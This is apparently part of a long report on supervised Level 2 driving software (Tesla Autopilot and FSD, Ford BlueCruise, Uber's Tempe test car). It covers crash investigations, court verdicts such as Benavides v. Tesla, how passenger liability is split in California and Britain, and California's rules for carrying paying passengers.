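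The figures don't show why drivers failed to act. NHTSA concluded that they were not sufficiently engaged in driving, but some may have seen the hazard and expected the car to deal with it, as many of the Swedish drivers did. In either case, they would brake late or not at all. When the hazard was visible for ten seconds, the driver was more likely looking away, because few people would watch a stopped fire engine get closer for that long without doing anything. When it was visible for five seconds, either explanation is plausible.

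The car's checks didn't distinguish the drivers who crashed from attentive ones. Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's early finding that many drivers in the crashes had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. Where video was available, a driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do much. NHTSA's final analysis found that drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged.

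Some drivers seem to have caused a crash by taking over without realising it. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. A taxi driver who rests a hand heavily on the wheel could make the same mistake, unless the system clearly shows whether it is still steering.

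NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system could operate. Autopilot resisted manual steering and, unlike the other systems NHTSA tested, did not resume by itself after the driver steered. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

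### The December 2023 recall

After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, about two million in the US. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might sometimes be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering off highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

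NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and said this had led to misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the updated software had continued to crash, and drivers could reverse part of the remedy.

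All the crashes in NHTSA's table happened before the recall, so they can't be used to answer that question. A fall in the number of suspended drivers wouldn't be enough to answer it either, because drivers can learn to respond just before the warnings escalate, as those in the IIHS study did.

Repeating NHTSA's measurements would be a better test. If the new warnings make drivers watch the road, crashes into hazards visible for more than five seconds should become much rarer per mile. Crashes into hazards visible for less than two seconds should change little, because even attentive drivers can rarely avoid them. If both kinds fell by the same amount, better software or easier driving conditions would be the more likely explanation.

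### Two Fords in hands-free mode

Tesla's critics have long recommended cameras that watch the driver's eyes. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways, has such a camera. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. In both crashes, neither the software nor the driver braked or steered away.

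In the first crash, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a lit highway in San Antonio, Texas, at night. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. The car alerted him to look at the road twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. He looked ahead for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds by one NTSB figure and about one second by another. He later told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

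The second alert came early enough for the driver to prevent the crash. The Ford was then about 270 metres from the Honda and could have stopped in about 80, so he had more than five seconds to start braking. But the alert was only for looking away too long and did not warn him of the stopped car ahead. The NTSB notes that it is hard to tell at night whether a distant vehicle is moving. A driver could meet the system's attention requirement by glancing up, seeing tail lights far ahead and looking back at the map, without recognising the danger.

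The camera system warned the driver after five seconds of looking away, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so a driver could look away most of the time without a warning. The system therefore rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, during the last five seconds before the crash.

Stationary vehicles were also a known weakness of the software. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for them above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it did not expect current emergency braking systems of this type to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. In that situation, the driver was the only dependable safeguard and had not been clearly told so. The driver of a car ahead,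 which had no cruise control, changed lanes in time.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in roadworks in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45 mph. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph when it hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. Given the road's curve, the Ford's driver could have seen the Hyundai for about five seconds. To stop in time, she had to brake hard within about 2.8 seconds, compared with about 6.5 seconds at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles. That car's driver lost control and hit the barriers, so the hazard was difficult even for someone who responded to it.

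The camera system recorded the Ford's driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something between her and the road. The NTSB also estimated that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired.

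The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers and their overreliance on the system. In San Antonio, it cited distraction by the navigation display and listed the failure of the Ford's systems to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it cited impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and likely phone use. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's decision to let the car cruise so far above the limit. The NTSB recommended that Ford's cameras add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and recognise a phone held in front of the driver. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That reply doesn't address the NTSB's main criticism, which was of how Ford designed the system to work. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office also took up the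 matter.

The investigation also shows that a manufacturer can be late to learn of a crash it must report to NHTSA, even a fatal one. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

NHTSA has also opened investigations into Tesla's newer software, which handles city streets. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency republished by 新浪汽车, describes two of them. The first began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, which makes the software and the driver more likely to fail at the same time. It covered about 2.4 million cars.

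The second investigation, from October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some drivers may have stopped expecting the car to run red lights, like Koopman's hypothetical driver who no longer expects it to run a stop sign.

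By December 2025 NHTSA was looking at 62 complaints. Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026, but the agency extended the deadline to 23 February, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Regulators say many of the drivers reported getting no warning before the car behaved erratically.

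Tesla and the drivers could both be right, because a Level 2 system is not guaranteed to warn the driver when it makes a mistake. But Tesla's argument shows only who was supposed to catch the mistake, not whether an ordinary driver could have caught it. That depends on how the car approached the junction. If it did not slow down over the last 100 metres, an attentive driver had time to brake. If it stopped at the light and then set off while the light was still red, the driver might have had less than a second. NHTSA could measure how much time the driver had in each crash, as it did for Autopilot.

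Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more fatal crashes in the federal records in which Tesla's software was listed as engaged. "Engaged" means only that the software was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Redactions often hide which system it was and whether it was still on at impact.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that initially seemed to involve Autopilot. It set aside 81, including 7 of the 29 fatal crashes, because they were unrelated to Autopilot or because Autopilot was not fully engaged. It could not determine the circumstances of another 131. When a company lists driving software as engaged in a fatal crash, the software therefore did not necessarily cause the crash. Software that was off at impact may still have contributed. In Tempe, the operator's steering switched off the car's software 0.02 seconds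 before the car hit the pedestrian.

### Comparing the cases

The completed investigations can be compared on the same four points:

| Case | Hazard visible for | Warning | Human's action | What the investigator blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | About 5.6 seconds; 2 to 4 seconds to start responding | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact | Operator's phone use; Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment; pedestrian's crossing; Arizona's oversight |
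| Tesla Autopilot, 109 frontal crashes, 2018–2022 | 5 seconds or more in 59 of them | Not reported for each crash; warnings did not keep drivers attentive | Mostly braked or steered in the last second, or not at all | Autopilot's inadequate checks on drivers |
| Ford, San Antonio, 2024 | About 12 seconds | Two alerts to look at the road; none about the stopped car | None | Driver's distraction and overreliance; failure to detect the stopped car; its position in the lane |
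| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | Up to 5 seconds | An earlier alert to look at the road; possibly a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds | None | Driver's impairment, distraction and overreliance; speeding; Ford's speed controls |

The agencies assign blame differently partly because they have different jobs. NHTSA was looking for a vehicle defect and found one in the way Autopilot kept drivers engaged. The NTSB looks for every cause of a single crash, and usually begins with the person who failed to brake. The same crash could lead to either conclusion. A report that names the driver first should not reassure a taxi company much, because the company chooses the software, the driver and the way it checks on both.

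These cases show how supervision fails but not how often, because investigators study crashes and never see the drivers who looked up in time. Suppose a car's software makes 10,000 mistakes involving hazards visible for at least five seconds, and drivers catch all but 59. It also makes 16 mistakes involving hazards visible for less than two seconds, and drivers catch half. The crash file would then contain 59 crashes of the first kind and 8 of the second, as NHTSA's does. Most of the crashes would involve hazards visible for at least five seconds, even though drivers caught 99.4% of those mistakes.

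By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Most of those encounters evidently ended safely, but the crash report does not show how often an operator had to step in.

Uber's recordings could also have shown how unusual the operator's behaviour was, but the company would have had to review a random sample of trips on which nothing went wrong. If many of her colleagues also spent a third of their time looking down, dismissing individuals would not solve the problem.

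## Court cases and liability when supervision fails

Crash investigators look for causes, while courts decide who must pay and whether anyone committed a crime. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but in a civil case an injured person usually has to show only that their account is more likely true than not. The same crash can therefore lead to a conviction for one person and an order to pay large damages for another.

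### Possible defendants

A passenger hurt in a supervised taxi could bring civil claims against several people and companies:

| Possible defendant | Main claim | What the passenger has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver or safety operator | Negligence | A careful person in that seat would have prevented the crash |
| Driver's employer | Liability for an employee | The driver was negligent while working |
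| Company that provides the ride (the carrier) | Breach of its duty to passengers | The company took too little care over the car, the driver or the service |
| Software maker | Design defect or failure to warn | The design or warnings were inadequate and contributed to the crash |
| Remote operator | Negligence | Careless driving or advice contributed to the crash |

Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would take in the same position. An employer must pay for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. Companies that carry passengers for pay may owe them more than ordinary care. California's Civil Code requires "the utmost care and diligence" of them, so a passenger there could argue that a taxi company should take precautions that nobody expects of a private owner, such as giving drivers regular breaks from supervising.

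Claims against the software maker fall under product liability. Florida courts, for example, use two tests for a design defect. Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The maker must also allow for foreseeable misuse, so a driver's inattention is not a complete defence. It can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, unless the danger is obvious or the user already knows about it.

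Several defendants can share the fault, in which case a jury gives each a percentage.

### Two drivers on probation

Prosecutors charged only one person over the Tempe crash, the operator of Uber's test car. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who was handling the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no detailed reasons, and the NTSB did not publish its criticism of Uber's safety culture until eight months later. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

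In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the wheel, but the data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. The driver pleaded no contest, which means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

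Both drivers' cases ended in pleas, so no jury had to decide how far trust in the software excuses a supervisor. The cases do suggest why prosecutors find drivers easier to convict than companies, though drivers are not necessarily more responsible. A driver's failure to brake takes a few seconds and leaves a record, while a company's failures may consist of dozens of decisions by people, none of whom was criminally careless.

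### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case, went to a federal jury in Miami in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

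The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence against both McGee and Tesla. McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance he would have covered in about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew he was responsible for stopping at signs. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake.

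But the car had also detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, and it did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on this road. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout.

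The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for and it did too little to keep them attentive. Their experts said that in 2019 Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as General Motors already did with Super Cruise, and disabled automatic steering for a week after three lockouts. Tesla introduced a similar suspension with its 2023 recall.

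Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom reasoned that a driver could know he was responsible for the car without understanding that it might not brake when he looked away. She dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. A taxi passenger who chose a ride because of the company's safety claims might find it easier to show reliance.

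In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone and argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. That argument is strong against the complaint that the car didn't brake, but weaker against the other complaints. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, or had locked McGee out for a week, he would have had to steer the car himself. The victims' experts conceded that he might still have reached for his phone. Under Florida law, though, a defect need only be a substantial cause of the injury, not the sole or main one.

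The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims separately. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the verdict suggests that the jury accepted the complaints about unsuitable roads and weak checks on the driver.

Tesla had to pay its share of the victims' losses and punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

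| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | About $243 million |

The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total and are the part most at risk on appeal. Florida allows them only for conduct as reckless as manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider them partly because the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not done so. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because Autopilot met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case partly because the evidence before her was much fuller.

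Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups that support Tesla, argues that the cap should be three times Tesla's share, or about $128 million. Bloom used the full $129 million loss, which puts the cap at $387 million. If the business groups are right, Tesla's total would fall to about $170 million even if the rest of the verdict stands. Tesla also asked for lower compensation and for punitive damages no higher than its share of that compensation, which would reduce its total to about $46 million.

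Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states supported Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

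The business groups also warn that large verdicts will discourage safety technology, because Tesla could have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers predicts the opposite, arguing that liability rewards companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The crash statistics described earlier weaken the business groups' warning, because they suggest that a company could drop automatic steering and keep emergency braking without making its cars more dangerous.

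### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Insurance Journal describes Tesla's other lawsuits over self-driving as ending without a trial, but two California state juries found for the company in 2023. In Los Angeles, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot and the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla pointed out that it told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets, and the jury awarded her nothing.

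In Riverside County, two passengers sued over a 2019 crash in which a Model 3 left a highway at 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire. The crash killed the driver and seriously injured both passengers. Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

These cases are hard to compare with *Benavides*. In Hsu's case, the jury was judging a driver who had used the system where Tesla told her not to. In Riverside, it was uncertain whether the software was steering. In *Benavides*, the Florida case, the data showed that Autopilot was on, and the victims had never agreed to ride in the car or supervise it. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver found 67% at fault would get nothing from Tesla in most states. California instead reduces an injured person's compensation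 by their share of the fault, however large.

Most other cases have ended in settlements. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). It has since been more willing to settle. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports at least four more Autopilot settlements by early 2026. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports another in June, over a pedestrian's death in a crash involving Full Self-Driving.

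In September 2026 Tesla settled a case closer to a taxi passenger's situation. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine blocking a lane of a California freeway at about 4 a.m. The driver died, and his brother, in the front passenger seat, was badly hurt. The judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation about Autopilot to proceed, and IT之家 attributes the settlement to that ruling. That is plausible but hard to check, because the terms are secret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, notes that the settlement spared Tesla a jury trial over Musk's marketing claims.

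Settlements pay some victims sooner, but make the trial record a poor guide to who is usually at fault. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach trial are likely to be ones they expect to win. Tesla may have taken *Benavides*, which it lost, to trial only because it misjudged its chances.

An injured person can sue both the driver and the maker. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued both (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

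### A passenger's claim in California

None of these cases involved a paying passenger and an employed driver, so the following example is invented. A taxi running Level 2 software in San Francisco suddenly swerves towards a parked lorry. The driver, who is watching the road, turns the wheel 1.2 seconds later, but the taxi hits the lorry almost at once. The passenger has $400,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and a jury values her pain and suffering at $600,000.

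Suppose first that one company runs the taxi and another makes the software. The passenger could start by claiming that the driver was negligent, and the taxi company would have to pay for her negligence. But she reacted faster than the average Level 2 driver in the experiments, which weakens the claim. It would be much stronger if the cabin camera showed her reading the ride app, or if the software had swerved at the same place the day before and she still had her hands in her lap.

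The passenger can also argue that the taxi company itself was at fault. The company would have to explain how it tested the software, what it did about earlier swerves, how it trained the driver and how long she had been on shift. Because the company owes passengers the utmost care, a jury might reject an answer it would accept from a private owner.

Her best claim would probably be the design-defect claim against the software maker. Passengers don't expect a taxi to steer into a parked lorry. She could also rely on California's risk-benefit test, under which the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once she shows that the design caused her injury. The maker would reply that the driver was there to correct such mistakes. But it can easily foresee that people need a second or two to react, so that reply is weak if the swerve left less time. A failure-to-warn claim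 would add little, since the driver already knew that the software could make mistakes.

What the passenger receives depends on what the jury finds:

| Jury's finding | Separate taxi company and software maker | One company in every role |
|---|---|---|
| Driver negligent; software not defective | Taxi company owes $1 million | Company owes $1 million |
| Driver 40% at fault; software 60% | Taxi company's share is $400,000; maker's share is $600,000 | Company owes $1 million |
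| Driver not negligent; software defective | Maker owes $1 million | Company owes $1 million |
| Driver not negligent; software not defective | Nothing, unless the taxi company was careless itself | Nothing, unless the company was careless in some other way |

In the second row, California law lets the passenger collect all of her medical bills and lost earnings from either company, which can then recover the other's share. For pain and suffering, each company pays only its own percentage, so the taxi company owes $240,000 and the maker $360,000. If one of them is a start-up with no money, she may not be able to collect its share of the pain and suffering damages.

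The last row shows the danger of splitting the work between software and a human. The maker persuades the jury that it designed the software reasonably for use with a driver, and the driver persuades them that nobody could have reacted in time. The passenger, who did nothing wrong, then has no one to pay her. California's Civil Code may help her, because it requires a carrier to provide vehicles that are "safe and fit" and doesn't excuse a carrier that fails to do so, even if it took care. That rule dates from 1872, and a court would have to decide whether software that swerves makes a taxi unfit.

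Tesla fills all three roles in the Bay Area, which simplifies the passenger's claim. She has to prove that at least one of the driver and the software was at fault, but not which was more to blame. Tesla also tells riders in its terms that the car needs active supervision, so it would be hard for the company to deny that its driver had a duty to watch the road.

The strict rules on defective products apply to companies that put products on the market, so Tesla could argue that they don't cover this passenger because it gave her a ride and never supplied her with a car. A court might reject that argument because Tesla built the car, but if the court accepted it, she would have to prove that Tesla was negligent in designing or using its software.

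Even when one company would pay all the damages either way, it may prefer to blame the driver. If its employee was careless, it pays damages in one case, but a finding that the software is defective could help the owners of many other cars sue and might support punitive damages. In California, an employer doesn't normally owe punitive damages for an employee's misconduct unless its senior managers were involved in it or approved of it.

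The same company also holds most of the evidence, including the software's records, the cabin video and the driver's training file. In *Benavides*, the victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding crash data that their expert later recovered. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom rejected the accusation of bad faith, but the dispute took up part of the trial. A passenger with a minor injury could hardly afford a forensic expert.

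A passenger has a harder claim when an Uber driver uses the software in his own Tesla. California law generally lets ride-hailing companies treat their drivers as independent contractors, so Uber would argue that it doesn't have to pay for the driver's negligence as an employer would. Tesla would point out that it didn't choose, train or supervise the driver.

### The same crash in London

Suppose the same swerve happens in one of the Uber and Wayve cars in London, with a safety operator at the wheel. Britain has a law meant to spare the victims of automated vehicles this kind of argument. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

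The passenger probably can't use that law. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that a vehicle counts as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Uber and Wayve's operator has to monitor the car. The law firm says this appears to rule out the insurer's automatic liability, though the answer depends on the car's operating mode and the operator's duties, not just on whether someone is in the seat.

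She would then have to claim under ordinary liability law. If the operator was negligent, his employer would be liable, and the car's insurer would normally pay. English courts hold all drivers, whatever their experience, to the standard of a competent and careful driver, so being new to the job would not excuse the operator. But this operator responded within 1.2 seconds, and a judge might well find that a competent driver could have done no better.

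Her other main claim would be against the maker. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable, without proof of negligence, for a product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Suing over software in a car is likely to require expert evidence, and the producer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. She could also claim that the companies were negligent in putting this version of the software on the road.

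So the passenger may lose the simplest way to get compensated because the car had an operator, even though the companies put the operator there to protect her. If the car had legally been driving itself, the insurer would have had to compensate her for the same swerve. In practice, an insurer might settle a modest claim without arguing over who was driving, but it would not have to.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 may not close this gap. The government plans to have the full regulations in place in late 2027, and the Act will protect the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for the way the car drives. But a car doesn't qualify as self-driving if someone has to watch it and be ready to intervene immediately. An operator who supervises a trial car could therefore still be prosecuted for the way it drives, and a passenger who can't prove negligence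 or a defect may still go without compensation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame an automated system's failures on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

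One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that this focus hides how the automation had left them poorly prepared, though she doesn't claim they made no mistakes. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators, and a supervising driver is in a similar position.

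The opposing view is that somebody has to be responsible for watching the road, and the person with the wheel and pedals is the obvious choice. Both sides in *Benavides* accepted that, in the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. A driver who risks prosecution has a strong reason to put the phone away, and if the law excused drivers whenever the software was on, more of them might stop watching. A clear duty on the driver also gives victims a simple claim, because it is much easier to show that a driver ran a stop sign than that software was defective.

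The Tempe case supports both views. The operator could steer and brake, and she would have had time to respond if she had been watching. But Uber had removed or neglected the other safeguards, and only the operator was convicted. The compensation came from Uber, which settled with the victim's relatives within two weeks of the crash.

*Benavides* doesn't fit Elish's pattern, even though the jury gave the driver twice as much of the blame as Tesla, because it also held Tesla liable for how its system had affected him. Hsu's case fits better, because the software made the steering error and she got nothing for her injuries. Civil law also protects employees better than private owners. California employers generally have to cover losses their employees incur by doing their jobs, so a taxi driver is unlikely to pay a passenger's damages herself. But an employer can't serve a driver's probation,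 so a moral crumple zone is more likely in criminal law.

The duty on the driver can deter only behaviour that the driver controls. It might have kept the Tempe operator off her phone, although it didn't stop McGee from carrying on after 23 lockouts. It would not have helped the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track while watching the road, and it can't make anyone react faster to a sudden swerve. A taxi company can do more to prevent these failures by choosing different software, shortening shifts or removing drivers who keep triggering warnings, so it makes sense for the company to bear the cost when it doesn't take such steps.

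The compensation argument also fails when the driver did nothing wrong. An injured passenger has no claim against a driver who was careful, as in the London example. Britain could fix this and still keep the driver's duty by extending the insurer's automatic liability to cars that a human has to monitor. The insurer would pay victims first and could then argue with the companies about whether the human or the software was at fault, with more money and better access to the evidence than the victims have.

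## Rules for carrying passengers under supervised software

Courts decide who pays after supervision has failed, but regulators can act sooner by deciding who may supervise software with passengers on board and what the company must report. California's passenger regulator has been considering such rules since August 2025 but still has not made any specifically for Level 2 taxis.

### How California's definition works

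In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which autonomous vehicles may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers for pay. According to a California Senate background paper, a manufacturer needs its DMV permits before it can apply for the CPUC's robotaxi permits. The DMV issues permits for testing, with or without a safety driver in the car, and for deployment, which means general use.

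The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the DMV's latest rules the most significant update since 2018. Manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one, and light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has its own pilot programmes, in which companies may not charge fares, and deployment programmes, in which they may. Both have one version for cars with a safety operator and another for driverless cars.

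California's autonomous-vehicle rules do not apply to a Level 2 taxi. The state's Vehicle Code does not count a car as autonomous if its driver-assistance systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". In the draft of its August 2025 order, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) explained that Level 2 cars neither need nor qualify for a DMV autonomous-vehicle permit, and that they cannot enter the CPUC's autonomous programmes without one. They come under the ordinary rules for hired cars.

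Tesla therefore runs its Bay Area service on a charter-party permit, the kind limousine companies use. It obtained the permit in March 2025. A year later Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service".

The state asks much more of a company whose software is legally autonomous, even if a human sits at the wheel:

| Requirement | Level 2 taxi with a driver | Autonomous taxi with a safety operator | Driverless taxi |
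|---|---|---|---|
| DMV autonomous-vehicle permit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for telling passengers and getting their consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly reports on trips and miles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public details of where and when the cars can drive | No | Yes, under the December 2026 decision | Yes |

The last two columns describe the CPUC's deployment programmes, in which companies can charge fares. Driverless companies also need approval to expand. According to the CPUC (2026), Waymo applied in January 2026 to enlarge its service area and supplemented the request in May, and staff approved it on 14 August. Tesla's Bay Area fleet roughly tripled in size during 2026 without that process.

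California's definition depends on what the technology can do without a human watching. Tesla already runs driverless cars in Texas. If it installed the same software in its Bay Area cars, it would be harder to argue that the software only assists a driver, even with a person at the wheel.

### What the missing reports would contain

Autonomous carriers report each trip's time and place, their mileage, and details of incidents, including the type of collision and any traffic citation. They also report stoppages, in which a car cannot proceed for at least two minutes without outside help. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) notes that Tesla gives the CPUC no trip locations, mileage or stoppage data.

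The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 showed how these definitions can help a regulator. At a conference three weeks later, Waymo's lawyer said the number of stopped cars was confidential. The CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) records that Judge Robert Mason, who was running the proceeding, immediately asked him to explain how it was confidential. Waymo (2026) then voluntarily disclosed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., in a fleet of 829 cars. After more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on autonomously. The total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, but it gave the public a figure to question. The public had only Tesla's statement that all its rides finished without interruption.

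Still, stoppages are a poor measure of a Level 2 service. A driver can steer a stuck car out of the way, so a company could report no stoppages even if its drivers had to take over several times a day. The reporting fields that Tesla lists in its objections include mileage, citations and wheelchair access, but not takeovers. Getting the same reports from Tesla as from Waymo would help the CPUC calculate a crash rate, but not c, the share of dangerous mistakes that drivers catch.

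### The questions the commission asked

The CPUC (2025) included driver assistance in the scope of its new rulemaking when it opened the proceeding on 28 August 2025. The draft order asked seven questions about Level 2:

1. How far should carriers allow these systems in paid rides?
2. What safety information should they give drivers?
3. Should they have to train drivers?
4. What should they tell passengers?
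5. Should anyone need a passenger's consent before the software goes on?
6. Should carriers have to buy extra insurance?
7. How could the systems increase risk, and what safeguards would help?

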